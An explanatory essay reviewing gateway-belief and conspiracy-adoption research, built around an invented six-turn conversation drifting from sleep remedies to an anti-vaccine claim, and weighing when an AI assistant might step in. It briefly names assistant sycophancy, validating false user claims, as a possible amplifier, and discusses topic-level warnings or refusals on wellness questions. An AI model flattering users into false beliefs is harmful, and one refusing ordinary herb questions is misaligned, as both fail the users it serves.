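# Does gateway-belief research tell AI assistants when to step in between wellness topics and anti-vaccine claims?

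## What do researchers mean by a gateway to conspiracy belief?

In research on misinformation, a gateway is a belief, topic or online group that leads people to other beliefs. The word comes from the study of drugs. *GatewayNet*, a paper on mining data for sequences, describes the original gateway hypothesis as the claim that using drugs such as tobacco, alcohol or cannabis makes a person more likely to use others later. Specialists have argued about this hypothesis since the 1970s. Researchers have since applied the word to climate science, online communities and conspiracy theories, not always with the same meaning. A conspiracy theory is a claim, contrary to the publicly accepted account, that a group has secretly coordinated to do harm.

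Some of this work links false beliefs about vaccines to esoteric groups, alternative cures and theories about a world government. If people really do travel that way, the designers of an AI assistant might want it to respond early, while a user is still asking about herbs. If they don't, an early response would lecture a great many people who were never heading anywhere. An invented conversation, in which one user sends six messages in an evening, gives the choice a definite shape:

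1. The user sleeps badly and asks whether magnesium or melatonin helps.
2. The user asks about herbal remedies in place of prescription sleeping pills, and mentions a friend who swears by energy healing.
3. The user remarks that doctors seem quick to prescribe pills, and asks how much drug companies earn from them.
4. The user complains that drug companies have hidden the results of trials that went badly.
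5. The user says that companies and regulators are working together to keep a cheap natural cure for insomnia off the market.
6. The user says that vaccines cause autism, and is thinking of putting off a two-year-old's next shots.

Turns 1 and 2 are about wellness topics, such as diet, supplements, natural remedies and spiritual healing, none of which implies a view on vaccines. Turn 3 is a fair question that shows some distrust, and the complaint in turn 4 has been true of particular companies. Turn 5 contains the first conspiracy theory, a mild one. Turn 6 contains an anti-vaccine claim, meaning a false statement about vaccine safety, effectiveness or purpose. If the user had only asked whether vaccines might cause autism, or admitted to worrying about it, that would not be an anti-vaccine claim. The thought of postponing the shots is vaccine hesitancy, which covers delay, doubt and refusal,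 and many people hesitate without believing in any conspiracy. The claim that vaccines cause autism becomes a conspiracy theory only when the speaker adds that somebody is covering it up.

### Three ideas that share the word

In the gateway belief model, the gateway is a person's estimate of how far scientists agree. The model dates from *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), which reports a survey experiment by van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues with 1,104 Americans. Participants estimated what percentage of scientists accept that humans are changing the climate. Most then saw a message about the actual level of agreement, while a control group did not, and everyone estimated again. The message raised the estimate by about 12.8 points. Each extra point was associated with a rise of about 0.15 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, in participants' own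 belief that humans are the cause, so the message raised that belief by roughly two points along this path. Changes in belief and worry in turn predicted a smaller change in support for public action.

Earlier studies had found the same associations in surveys taken at a single point in time. The experiment added random assignment, but only of the message, so the later links in the chain rest on a statistical model of which changes go together. The gateway here is a correct belief that leads toward accepted science rather than conspiracy belief.

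The gateway conspiracy hypothesis is the claim that adopting one conspiracy theory makes a person more likely to adopt others later. Granados Samayoa, Moore and colleagues (2022) named it in *A gateway conspiracy?*, using two panel surveys that questioned the same people months apart. One survey covered 107 Americans and the other 1,037 British residents. The researchers tested whether belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories was associated with a later rise in conspiracist ideation, a person's general tendency to accept conspiracy theories, measured by questionnaire. One item on the American questionnaire, "New and advanced technology which would harm current industry is being suppressed", is nearly the same as turn 5. A user who reaches turn 5 may therefore be showing a tendency they already had, which is the main difficulty with reading the turn as a gateway.

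The hypothesis builds on an older observation. Goertzel, in *Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (1994), surveyed 348 New Jersey residents and found that people who believed in one conspiracy were more likely to believe in others. A single survey cannot show which belief came first, so researchers use panel surveys to try to find out. A more recent panel study, summarised by Dolan (2025) in *New research supports the "rabbit hole" model of conspiratorial thinking*, found effects in the same direction, but they were small.

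Sociologists use the term more narrowly. Henrich Greve of the business school INSEAD and three co-authors studied public Twitter posts from the first half of 2020, and they reserve "gateway" for the milder, more plausible theories that users tend to share first. In *How Conspiracy Talk Helps People Make Sense of the World*, published by INSEAD Knowledge, Greve gives the examples of false-positive COVID tests and miscounted deaths. Granados Samayoa and colleagues hold that any conspiracy theory can be a gateway. Three of the four Twitter researchers have since revised their account. In *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions*, Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) argue that a gateway theory is the one closest to what many users already believe. They also found that the most common first theory was not among those that users followed up fastest. "Gateway" can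 thus mean a theory that many users start with or one that strongly pushes users toward others, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

In a third sense, a gateway is a community. Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and West (2019), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, traced users through more than 72 million comments to test whether viewers progress from milder political channels to far-right ones. Non-profits and journalists had already voiced that suspicion. Mamié, Horta Ribeiro and West (2021), in *Are Anti-Feminist Communities Gateways to the Far Right?*, did similar work on Reddit and YouTube and added comparison groups, but neither study was about health.

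The health version comes from Silva (2024), *Antivax and off-label medication communities on brazilian Telegram*, which uses a different kind of data. Silva sorted 855 Brazilian groups and channels by their titles and descriptions, then counted the invitation links from one category to another. In this sense, a gateway community is an online group whose links or invitations point its members to groups on another theme. The counts don't record whether any member followed those links.

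No "gateway-belief model of conspiracy adoption" exists. The phrase combines "gateway belief" from the consensus experiments with "adoption" from the Twitter research, and people who use it often also have in mind the esoteric entrance from the Telegram study. The University of Cambridge's *Gateway Belief Model* page, maintained by a laboratory working on the model, lists applications to climate change, vaccine hesitancy, genetically modified organisms and Brexit, but not to conspiracy adoption. The closest anyone has come to combining these ideas is the "gateway (mis)belief model" of Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), who reanalysed two experiments in which participants saw misinformation about climate science. In the larger experiment, people who saw the misinformation estimated scientific agreement at about 63 percent, compared with 72 percent in the control group, and their support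 for action also fell slightly. This finding concerns the effect of one false message on one estimate and does not describe a sequence of beliefs.

The merged phrase does some harm because it makes a path from wellness to conspiracy belief seem backed by a randomised experiment that did not test it.

### What each idea implies for the six turns

Under the gateway belief model, the assistant would state the medical consensus at turn 6. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach, 2015) describes an experiment that used this kind of message, showing participants that 90 percent of medical scientists agree vaccines are safe. Whether the effect holds for vaccination is disputed, including in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*. The model doesn't cover supplements, sleep or distrust of drug companies, so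 it offers no guidance for turns 1 to 5.

The assistant should state the consensus among scientists, because that is the variable in the model. The claim in turn 6 is still false, but it would now be wrong to say that "health authorities agree" it is. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reported in November that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had changed its website to suggest that vaccines may cause autism. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reported that by August 2026 the president was publicly blaming childhood vaccines for a rise in autism, while the health secretary's research had yet to produce evidence of a link. The same month, *RFK Jr.'s Falsehood-Filled CNN Interview* (Yandell, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found false, misleading and baseless claims in the secretary's account of the science on autism and vaccination, among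 other subjects.

The gateway conspiracy hypothesis suggests stepping in at turn 5, where the first conspiracy theory appears. In Greve's version, the reason is that people at the gateway stage have not yet fully detached from reality and may be more open to correction, according to *Making Sense Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2022), a press release from the American Sociological Association. Greve goes further in the INSEAD article, saying that supplying facts does not work on people already committed to conspiracy beliefs. Taken literally, this conflicts with the consensus experiments, whose method is to supply a fact. Greve's claim and the experiments may apply to different people, since a parent who has picked up one false claim about autism is hardly the committed denier Greve describes. An assistant at turn 6 usually can't tell which kind of person it is talking to.

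People who propose responding at turn 1 or 2, to the wellness or esoteric theme itself, have gateway communities in mind. The evidence does not support this proposal well. In Silva's network, esoteric groups were the largest source of invitations to groups promoting unproven cures such as chlorine dioxide, while the main links into anti-vaccine groups came from groups about a New World Order. Taken at face value, these links suggest that energy healing in turn 2 would lead more readily to a dubious remedy than to the anti-vaccine claim in turn 6. Silva also collected only groups and channels already identified as conspiracy theory communities, so the data do not include a person who wonders about magnesium but belongs to none of them.

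### Ways of stepping in

The proposals differ in what prompts the assistant to intervene. A topic-level intervention is a warning, correction or restriction that the assistant applies because of the subject, before any false claim appears. An example would be adding a note on vaccine safety to the answer about herbal remedies in turn 2. A claim-level intervention responds to a specific false claim, so it comes at turn 6, or at turn 5 if the assistant considers the claim about a suppressed insomnia cure specific enough to correct.

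A trajectory-level intervention responds to drift, a gradual change from one topic or belief to another over several turns of a conversation or over weeks. By turn 4, the example has drifted from remedies to profits to concealment. On its own, turn 4 would warrant an ordinary answer about unpublished trials. An assistant that tracks the trajectory might give the same answer but take more care to separate what companies have done from what they have not.

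When an assistant should step in is a separate question from how strongly it should. A sentence of context at turn 2 takes the user a few seconds to read, while refusing to discuss herbs leaves the user without an answer.

The assistant should respond at turn 6 regardless of gateway research, because the claim is false and a child's vaccinations depend on it, however the user arrived there. Gateway research matters to the extent that someone wants to use it to justify stepping in sooner, based on a topic, the direction of the conversation or a mild theory that would otherwise get a light answer.

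### What a gateway finding has to show

Four conditions stand between a gateway finding and a rule about timing: order, causation, predictive power and transfer to chatbots.

Order means that the supposed gateway comes before the later belief in the same person. Goertzel's survey could not show this, and neither can invitation links, because they show a direction but not when anyone followed them. Panel surveys and dated posts are better evidence of order, but the first belief they record may not be the person's first. For example, a Twitter user may have believed that deaths were miscounted long before first posting about it.

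Causation means that the earlier step makes the later one more likely, and that the two do not simply come from the same disposition. *The "Gateway" hypothesis*, a review of research on whether e-cigarettes lead young people to smoke, describes many studies that found an association. Yet one analysis identified 34 risk factors that raise the use of both products, and none of the supporting studies had accounted for most of them. Agreement among studies that share this gap adds little evidence of causation. Mamié and colleagues called their comparison groups "counterparts" because "controls" would imply a causal design they did not have. In the example, a user with a settled distrust of institutions might bring up both the hidden cure and the vaccines, and talking that user out of the claim in turn 5 would not change the one in turn 6.

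Predictive power depends on how many of the people who show the early sign go on to the later belief. Studies often report the reverse. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that a large percentage of users who consumed far-right content had earlier consumed milder channels, but this does not show how many viewers of the milder channels moved on to far-right content. An assistant at turn 2 needs the second kind of figure. It also needs the base rate, the share of all users who hold anti-vaccine beliefs, because an interest in herbs is informative only to the extent that users who have it are more likely than users overall to hold those beliefs.

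A sign can help predict who will adopt conspiracy beliefs without causing anyone to adopt them. An assistant may still use it to decide where to pay attention, though removing the sign would prevent nothing. A real cause may be so weak, or so common among people who never adopt conspiracy beliefs, that an assistant acting on it would mostly step in with the wrong users.

Transfer means that a pattern from social platforms or surveys also holds in a conversation with an assistant. Differences between the settings could make the pattern stronger or weaker. Tschofenig and colleagues found that users' later adoptions rose with the number of their contacts who were sharing a theory, and a private chat has no such contacts. However, the assistant answers every message and may be prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or validate what the user says whether or not it is true. The panel surveys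 were also months apart, while turns in a conversation are minutes apart. The anti-vaccine claims differ too, since the "anti-vaccine" category in the Twitter data covers microchips, forced sterilisation and a pandemic staged to sell vaccines, and its definition does not mention autism.

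## Do social media users move from esoteric or conspiracy themes to anti-vaccine claims?

Most of the evidence for a route from esoteric themes to anti-vaccine claims comes from maps of links between online groups. Fewer studies follow individual users over time, and those mostly begin with people who were already posting about conspiracy theories. Researchers therefore know very little about what happens to someone at turn 1 or 2 of the example conversation, though they know a fair amount about what people do once they reach something like turn 5.

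### Links between Telegram groups

Silva's Telegram study has "esotericism as a gateway" in its subtitle, which seems to support responding to esoteric topics early. Of the 855 communities, 111 were anti-vaccine and 84 promoted what Silva calls off-label medication. In medicine, that term means prescribing an approved drug for a purpose regulators have not approved. Silva uses it more loosely, for drugs such as ivermectin and hydroxychloroquine and for chlorine dioxide, a bleach that sellers promote as a miracle cure. "False cures" is a better name for most of this. By August 2024, members of these 195 communities had written about 5.4 million posts and comments.

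Communities whose title and description named no theme went into a category called general conspiracy. Silva published the counts of invitation links in a series of papers on the same 855 communities. The table below combines figures from the vaccine paper with one from a companion paper, Silva (2024), *Apocalypse, survivalism, occultism and esotericism communities on Brazilian Telegram*.

| Theme | Links sent to anti-vaccine groups | Links received from anti-vaccine groups |
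|---|---|---|
| New World Order | 6,091 | 6,260 |
| General conspiracy | 2,757 | 9,403 |
| Apocalypse and survivalism | 1,920 | 2,436 |
| Globalism | fewer than 1,920 | 10,066 |

Silva lists only the three largest sources of links to anti-vaccine groups, which is why the globalism figure is an upper limit.

Silva concludes that New World Order and apocalypse groups are the main gateways to anti-vaccine narratives. (The New World Order is a supposed plot by a secret elite to set up a world government.) But every theme in the table received more links from anti-vaccine groups than it sent to them. The difference is small for New World Order groups, while general conspiracy groups received more than three links for every one they sent. If links indicate gateways, anti-vaccine groups are a gateway to other conspiracy theories at least as much as those theories are a gateway to anti-vaccine groups,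 and Silva also describes anti-vaccine groups as a gateway. One sentence in the paper's conclusion says the 10,066 links run from globalism groups to anti-vaccine groups, but this contradicts both the results and the list of key findings.

The ranking of gateways also depends heavily on whether one counts total links or links per community, because raw counts favour large categories. New World Order, the largest category with 148 communities, sent about 41 links per community to anti-vaccine groups, while the 33 apocalypse communities sent about 58 each. According to *Climate change denial and anti-science communities on brazilian Telegram* (2024), another paper in the series, 14 communities that deny climate change sent 1,756 links, or about 125 each. Few people would conclude from this that doubting climate science is the main route to refusing vaccines.

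Esoteric groups sent most of their links to groups other than anti-vaccine ones. The 39 occult and esoteric communities sent 7,367 links to false-cure groups and received 2,774 back. They sent the next most, 2,924, to UFO groups. The third-largest source of links to anti-vaccine groups sent 1,920. Esoteric groups were not among the top three, so they must have sent fewer than that, at most about a quarter of the number they sent to false-cure groups. These counts support Silva's subtitle well for false cures but poorly for vaccines.

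Users could still move in two steps, from esoteric interests to a false cure and then to an anti-vaccine claim. In the companion paper, Silva describes the 7,367 links as leading to vaccine denialism in this way. The counts for the second step are modest. The top three destinations for links from false-cure groups were esoteric groups (2,774), globalism groups (2,521) and New World Order groups (1,948), so anti-vaccine groups received fewer than 1,948. Some users may also move the other way, from anti-vaccine claims to false cures, because sellers marketed chlorine dioxide as a "vaccine detox" to people who already believed that a vaccine had poisoned them. Anti-vaccine groups sent 1,594 links to false-cure groups.

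The closest evidence of a sequence in Silva's data is a change in vocabulary. In 2019, "energy" was a prominent word in the anti-vaccine communities, which Silva takes as a sign of esoteric or alternative interests. In 2020, "vaccine", "covid" and "freedom" replaced it. Some groups may have changed subject while keeping the same members, so a person interested in energy healing could have met anti-vaccine claims without joining a new group. But the pandemic gave everyone a reason to talk about vaccines, and word counts can't show whether the same people wrote about energy in 2019 and vaccines in 2020.

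### Why a link is not a person moving

Silva's counts don't show whether anyone followed an invitation. People who did may have looked around and left, or may already have belonged to both groups. Silva anonymised the data and did not track individual members between communities. The user totals count a person once for every group they joined.

The link counts also include repeated invitations to the same community. Silva counted 7,367 links from 39 esoteric communities to 84 false-cure communities, but only 3,276 pairings are possible. An administrator who posts one invitation every morning for a year adds 365 links, even if no reader joins the other community.

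Silva found the communities by searching for keywords that included "occultism", "esotericism" and "alternative cures", then following invitations posted in communities already in the collection. A meditation group with no ties to conspiracy theorists was therefore unlikely to be included. The esoteric groups are in the data partly because someone linked to them, so it is unsurprising that they are well connected. The counts also leave out invitations to groups about topics such as football or cooking, so they don't show what share of all invitations led to conspiracy theories.

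Website referrals are a more direct measure of movement because they record that someone followed a link. *Using website referrals to identify unreliable content rabbit holes* (2025) found that visitors to one unreliable site were fairly unlikely to go on to another, and that unreliable sites kept their visitors better than reliable sites did. Telegram users may behave differently, but the finding suggests that a dense network of links is not enough to show that people follow them.

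Even when people do join a new community, they may not stay. Attanasio, Corso and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities*, studied r/conspiracy, the largest conspiracy forum on Reddit, in 2019. After the financier Jeffrey Epstein died in custody that August, posts from the forum reached Reddit's homepage, exposing it to millions of people who had not looked for it. The researchers compared newcomers from the month after his death with newcomers from the weeks before it, when he was under arrest. The later newcomers wrote less like established members and stopped posting sooner. Over five months, the researchers did not find that chance encounters with conspiracy content led to lasting radicalisation.

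Attanasio and colleagues used the time people arrived to infer how they had found the forum, but some of the later newcomers must have found it on their own. They also counted only people who posted, so the data leave out anyone who was convinced by reading but never posted. Still, if a place on the homepage brought in mostly short-term visitors, a link at the bottom of a Telegram message is probably not much better at attracting people who stay.

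### Alternative-health pages on Facebook

*Mainstreaming of conspiracy theories and misinformation* (Johnson, Velásquez and colleagues, 2021) is the link study closest to turn 2 of the example. It mapped about a thousand Facebook pages involved in disputes over health, with more than 100 million users between them. The map connects one page to another when the first links to the second, because the link directs the first page's users there. Some of the pages were for parents, on subjects such as breastfeeding, homeschooling and special needs. Others promoted conspiracy theories older than the pandemic, about fluoride, 5G masts or the trails behind aircraft.

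Parenting pages and conspiracy pages had very few direct links, but alternative-health pages on homeopathy, naturopathy and spiritual healing connected them. Johnson and colleagues measured this with betweenness centrality, which reflects how often a page lies on the shortest route between two other pages. During 2020 the betweenness of the alternative-health pages rose by up to 40 percent. Links shifted so that more routes ran through these pages, although they gained no links overall. On the researchers' map, which places heavily linked pages closer together, the distance between parenting pages and conspiracy pages shrank by 22 percent.

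Most posts on the alternative-health pages were not about vaccines or conspiracies. The misinformation appeared in replies to comments on the posts. One example combined a third world war, 5G, vaccines, oil rigs and vitamins. The pages' own message was more cheerful, saying that the immune system has untapped strength and that parents can give their child the best one possible. Johnson and colleagues think this message made the misinformation easier for parents to accept, often without anyone intending it. They think parents are drawn to conspiracy theories mainly by the control they feel they can have over a child's immune system, and less by worry about vaccine safety.

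This is better evidence for a wellness route than anything in the Telegram data, because the parenting pages were ordinary ones that the researchers did not select for conspiracy theories. It has the same gap, though, because a 40 percent rise in betweenness means only that more short routes pass through a page. It doesn't measure how many parents took one, read down to the replies and came to believe what they found there. Johnson and colleagues note that parents in these communities often report back on advice they have tried, so some of them act on what they read. The study also separates the subject of homeopathy from the misinformation, and a warning on every post about homeopathy would have appeared on many that had nothing to do with vaccines.

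The remedy that Johnson and colleagues propose doesn't involve restricting the alternative-health pages. It comes from a simple model of how concerned a parenting community is, judged by how much its members post on the matter. Concern has a possible peak, and the gap ε between the present level and that peak changes over time as

ε(t) = ε(0) · e^(−(a + g)t)

where a is the rate at which concern would settle by itself and g is the combined pull of other pages. Pages that oppose official health advice add to g, and reassuring pages subtract from it. When a + g is positive, the gap closes and concern climbs to its peak. When enough reassurance makes a + g negative, the gap widens and concern falls toward zero.

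After fitting the model to activity in 2020, the researchers calculated that reducing g by 82 percent, which they call modest, would make concern in parenting communities start to fall. They suggest Facebook could achieve part of this reduction by giving more prominence to links between parenting pages and pages on unrelated subjects such as pets. People on those pages had seen the same material and weren't worried. Nobody has tested this on real users, and a model this simple can fit one year of data and still wrongly predict what would happen if Facebook intervened.

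Johnson and colleagues are also wary of correcting individual claims. The rumour that COVID vaccines contain tracking devices grew out of a misreading of a real paper on quantum dots, and they argue, without experimental evidence, that labelling the rumour bad science could make people more concerned. In one of their simulations, protecting people against misinformation about genetically modified food pushed many conspiracy pages further from the parenting pages but brought a few much closer.

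### The first theory a Twitter user shares

The best-known evidence on the order in which people take up conspiracy theories comes from Twitter. In *Online Conspiracy Groups* (2022), Greve and three co-authors analyzed about 700,000 tweets that about 8,000 users posted between January and July 2020. They used a topic model, which groups short texts by the words that tend to occur together, to sort the tweets into 13 conspiracy theories about COVID-19. The theories fell into two families, one in which the virus was a hoax or an exaggeration and one in which somebody had released it on purpose. The researchers then looked at which theory each user had shared first.

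According to the ASA press release, 40 percent of users first shared one of the milder gateway theories, compared with the 16 percent expected if they had picked theories at random. The most common starting point was the theory that tests were giving false positives. *A Sense of Community Helped Spread COVID Conspiracies on Twitter* (Walsh, 2022), written for Stanford's business school, reports that users shared the false-positive theory first 27 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for theories about Bill Gates. Automated accounts, by contrast, went straight to the extreme theories. This supports the researchers' account, because it suggests the milder start has something to do with how people take up such ideas and not only with which theories were circulating at the time.

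The researchers argue for correcting gateway theories early partly because they think people at this stage are still open to persuasion. Paul Vicinanza, one of the four, gave Walsh another reason: platforms usually target the most extreme theories and ban the people who spread them, but by then those theories can attach to a milder belief that people already hold. Correcting the milder belief would happen sooner and would not require banning anyone. It would also take less effort, since a small number of theories accounts for so many first steps.

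The case has limits. If 40 percent of users began with a gateway theory, 60 percent began with something else, and a policy aimed only at gateways would have missed their first step. The sample also included only users who went on to spread conspiracy theories. In the spring of 2020, plenty of people must have wondered whether the death counts were right, read an explanation and thought no more about it, but they are not in the data. The study therefore doesn't show what share of doubters moved on to extreme theories.

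How users were selected also matters. Tschofenig and colleagues, who went back to these users' tweets, explain that the sample consisted of people who had used one of two hashtags, #coronahoax and #virushoax. Someone who tweets that the virus is a hoax is likely to say early on that the tests and death counts are wrong, because the hoax theory consists of those claims. A sample collected through hashtags about bioweapons might have produced different gateways. The 16 percent benchmark is also rough. The researchers usually mention two gateways, false-positive tests and miscounted deaths, and two theories out of 13 is about 15 percent. The benchmark therefore seems to treat every theory as equally easy to come across, although some were surely more common than others.

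Doubts about tests and death counts concern official statistics and have little in common with magnesium or energy healing. None of the 13 theories was about a wellness topic. In the example conversation, the closest equivalent to a Twitter gateway is turn 4 or 5, where the user suspects drug companies of hiding trial results and then of suppressing a cure.

In a later study of the same crisis, *Online Conspiracy Rabbit Hole as a Semantic Cascade*, a chapter of their book *Ctrl+Alt+Doubt*, Rao and Greve (2026) found that users tend to move between theories that are close in meaning. They measured closeness with embeddings, which represent words and sentences as points in a mathematical space so that texts used in similar ways lie near each other. Users took up new theories faster the more they had already endorsed and the more recently they had added one. They moved to theories distant in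 meaning mainly when a new crisis began. For example, when the Black Lives Matter protests began in 2020, people who had been explaining the pandemic with conspiracy theories made up distant new ones to explain the protests.

Tschofenig and colleagues measured the acceleration by using language models to pick out tweets that endorsed a conspiracy theory rather than mentioned or mocked it, a distinction topic models cannot reliably make. Just after a user's first endorsement, the rate of endorsing another theory was nearly 20 times the rate among users who had not yet endorsed any. The raised risk lasted about 17 days after the first theory and about 38 days after the seventh. People who publicly endorse one theory therefore often endorse another within weeks. Part of that jump may reflect the kind of person who endorses conspiracy theories, so the finding does not establish whether one belief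 causes the next.

They also found what they call a settler effect. Users were slow to adopt a first theory in a new region of meaning, but then quickly adopted neighbouring ones. This is relevant to the gap between turns 5 and 6. One theory in the Twitter data held that hydroxychloroquine is a secret cure which drug companies and health authorities suppress for profit or to push vaccines. This resembles turn 5, though the drug is different, and it already mentions vaccines. If people move between neighbouring ideas, a user who believes in a suppressed cure is closer to an anti-vaccine claim than a user who asks about herbs. But neither team mapped any wellness topics, so the distance from herbs to vaccines is unknown.

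Tschofenig and colleagues then simulated several ways of slowing the spread. Preventing users' first public endorsement of a conspiracy theory worked better than blocking them from posting for a week. It worked about as well as shadow banning (hiding a user's posts without telling them), even when the simulated platform was good at detecting whom to ban. These results depend on the model and on someone being able to prevent a first endorsement. They also concern a user's first conspiracy theory of any kind, so they don't support stepping in while the user is still on a topic that involves no conspiracy.

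### Movement on Reddit

Reddit's archives go back further than a few months of tweets and include what people wrote before they took an interest in conspiracies. Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2020), in *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?*, used them to find 30,000 people who later joined one of 56 conspiracy communities, and matched them with 30,000 similar people who did not. Social factors predicted joining more strongly than users' individual characteristics did. Future members had already exchanged comments with people from the conspiracy communities and had been rejected elsewhere on Reddit. Matching can't rule out every hidden difference between the two groups, but it is a better design than looking only at those who joined.

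People's engagement varies a good deal after they join a conspiracy forum. In *Pathways through Conspiracy*, Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2022) followed 36,314 users from their first comment on r/conspiracy to the end of 2020, across 169 million comments. They divided each person's comments into ten equal chronological batches and calculated the share of activity in each batch that took place in forums that share many users with r/conspiracy. An algorithm then grouped the curves into four patterns, in which engagement stayed high, stayed low, rose or fell. Human judges who checked a small sample agreed with the algorithm about 80 percent of the time.

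People whose engagement stayed high or rose drifted toward forums that cover all kinds of conspiracies, picked up the insiders' vocabulary and kept returning to threads with a small group of regulars. People whose engagement fell kept to particular topics, talked with a wider range of people and never adopted the community's language to the same degree, although some had been very active at the start. Angry and anxious language became less common in all four groups. Many people who post on a conspiracy forum for a year or more are therefore becoming less engaged, and an assistant that treated every remark like turn 5 as a sign of growing involvement would misjudge them.

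The study probably understates how common leaving is. It included only people who wrote at least 20 comments on r/conspiracy over at least a year, which excludes anyone who lost interest after a few weeks. The researchers also dropped the roughly 4 percent of users who had already spent more than a tenth of their activity in other conspiracy forums, so that r/conspiracy would be a shared starting point. They measured where people posted, which is only a rough guide to what they believed, since some may have gone there to argue or mock.

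The only trace of esotericism in these results is that Reddit's occult forum is among the ten most similar to r/conspiracy, judged by the users they share. This overlap is measured across the whole site and doesn't show which interest came first. The occult is also quite different from a wellness topic such as sleep supplements. Phadke and colleagues did not track vaccine posts separately.

In *The Structure and Dynamics of the Online MAHA-sphere*, Ahmed, Nepal and Kautz (2026) tracked individual Reddit users from year to year. MAHA stands for "Make America Healthy Again", a movement associated with Robert F. Kennedy Jr. that combines an interest in whole food and exercise with criticism of vaccines, fluoride and the drug industry. The study covered 45,599 users who had posted on such subjects every year from 2020 to 2025. A language model classified each post on 12 themes as for, against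 or neutral toward the MAHA position. For each pair of consecutive years, the researchers then counted how many users who had taken the MAHA side on one theme made a different theme their main subject the following year.

The largest movement into vaccine posts came from opponents of fluoride in drinking water. Between 2020 and 2021, 25 percent of them made vaccines their main subject, compared with 18 percent of mask opponents. Both groups kept moving toward vaccines in later years, but at lower rates, and climate sceptics did so in three of the five pairs of years. People also moved from vaccines to other subjects, consistent with the Telegram links. Of those who had posted against vaccines, 6.8 percent turned to attacking science more generally in 2021–22, and 11 percent did in 2023–24.

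These percentages measure changes in users' main subject, which are not always changes in belief. Someone could have opposed both fluoride and vaccines in 2020 and written more about vaccines in 2021 because that was when most people were offered one. Ahmed and colleagues found that the shift was larger for fluoride opponents than for people posting on other themes, so the news doesn't fully explain it. But fluoride opponents may already have been more hostile to vaccines and simply been writing about something else. The users are also unusual, since few people post about contested health topics every year for six years.

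The study is especially useful because it includes people who promoted exercise and whole food, the themes closest to turn 1, as well as people who attacked public health measures. Ahmed and colleagues describe shifts to vaccine posts from fluoride, masks and climate, but not from food or exercise. They kept only shifts of at least 5 percent that were clearly more common than the same shift from other themes, so they could have missed a smaller shift from food or exercise.

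## Does believing one conspiracy theory lead to believing another?

People who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe a second. This may be because belief in one theory causes belief in the next, which is the gateway conspiracy hypothesis, or because a lasting trait, such as distrust of institutions, makes a person receptive to both. Talking the user out of believing in the suppressed cure at turn 5 would help prevent the vaccine claim at turn 6 only if the first explanation is right.

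Most of the evidence comes from repeated surveys of the same people. The results suggest that any effect of one conspiracy belief on another is very small, and researchers disagree about whether the surveys show an effect at all.

### Why the correlation fits both explanations

Goertzel, whose 1994 survey found the correlation in New Jersey, suggested that conspiracy beliefs can form a "monological belief system", in which each belief serves as evidence for the others. *Topic Modeling Reveals Distinct Interests within an Online Conspiracy Forum* describes one possible mechanism from earlier research. Someone who believes that one group can carry out a huge plot in near-perfect secrecy may conclude that other groups probably can too, even if the plots have nothing else in common. A user who decides that regulators helped hide a cure might therefore find it easier to believe that they are hiding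 something about vaccines.

In *Do COVID-19 Conspiracy Theory Beliefs Form a Monological Belief System?*, Miller (2020) analyzed survey answers about 11 theories. Beliefs in the theories were all positively correlated, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.63, and a single statistical factor accounted for nearly all their shared variation. Miller took this as strong support for a monological system. But a single factor would also appear if one trait influenced all 11 beliefs and the beliefs had no effect on each other.

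The evidence for the trait explanation is similar and has a similar weakness. In *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures*, Bruder, Haffke and colleagues (2013) measured general suspicion with a short questionnaire that doesn't mention particular events. Scores correlated with belief in each of 33 specific theories, at 0.50 on average. A suspicious outlook may make people quicker to accept specific theories, but accepting several theories would presumably also lead people to agree that secret organisations have a lot of influence.

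Some of the correlation may come from people who reject conspiracy theories. Earlier research found that people who thought Osama bin Laden was already dead before American soldiers arrived were also more likely to think he was still alive. Newswise's *Conspiracy theorists may not always think rationally* describes later work by van Prooijen and colleagues, which found that the positive correlation between such contradictory theories came from people who accepted the official story and so rejected both. Among people who doubted the official story, the correlation was negative, because they tended to choose one alternative. Hagen (2018), in *Conspiracy Theorists and Monological Beliefs Systems*, argues more broadly that the studies usually cited for monological thinking have not shown anything wrong with how conspiracy theorists in particular reason.

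### The gateway conspiracy studies

Granados Samayoa and colleagues tried to go beyond correlation by surveying people at two different times. In June 2020, they asked 501 American online workers whether they believed that someone had deliberately introduced COVID-19 for sinister purposes and that its danger had been deliberately exaggerated, along with ten questions measuring conspiracist ideation. In December, 107 of the workers answered five of those ten questions again.

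Among people with the same ideation score in June, those who believed the COVID theories more strongly had higher scores in December. People whose COVID beliefs were one standard deviation stronger (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on later ideation. COVID beliefs accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in December scores, beyond what the June scores predicted. They also predicted belief in voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election after the researchers adjusted for political orientation and earlier ideation.

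The British study was larger and found a smaller effect, with a coefficient of 0.16. Participants answered questions about their general suspicion in March 2020 and again in November and December, and about COVID in April. The published correlations imply that COVID beliefs added only about 2 percent to the variation explained in later suspicion.

Neither study can rule out the trait explanation. Adjusting for earlier ideation only partly accounts for a person's general tendency to believe conspiracy theories, because ten questions cannot fully measure it. In the American study, COVID beliefs and ideation already correlated at 0.68 in June. The COVID answers were therefore a further measure of how suspicious a person was, and they could have predicted the December score without causing any change. In the British study, anyone who grew more suspicious during the month between the first two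 surveys would have tended to score higher on both the COVID questions and the final ones.

The British COVID questions are also doubtful as a measure of conspiracy belief. Participants rated the statements that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan and that it was no more dangerous than flu. Neither statement describes a plot to do harm, and the answers to the two correlated at only 0.25.

The researchers also could not test whether general suspicion leads to COVID beliefs, because they had no later measure of those beliefs. They suggest that the two may reinforce each other, and other psychologists agree that this is possible in *Conspiracy Mentality Versus Belief in Conspiracy Theories* (2024). Only 23 percent of the Americans invited back in December took part, but this is a less serious problem than it looks because dropping out was unrelated to either conspiracy measure.

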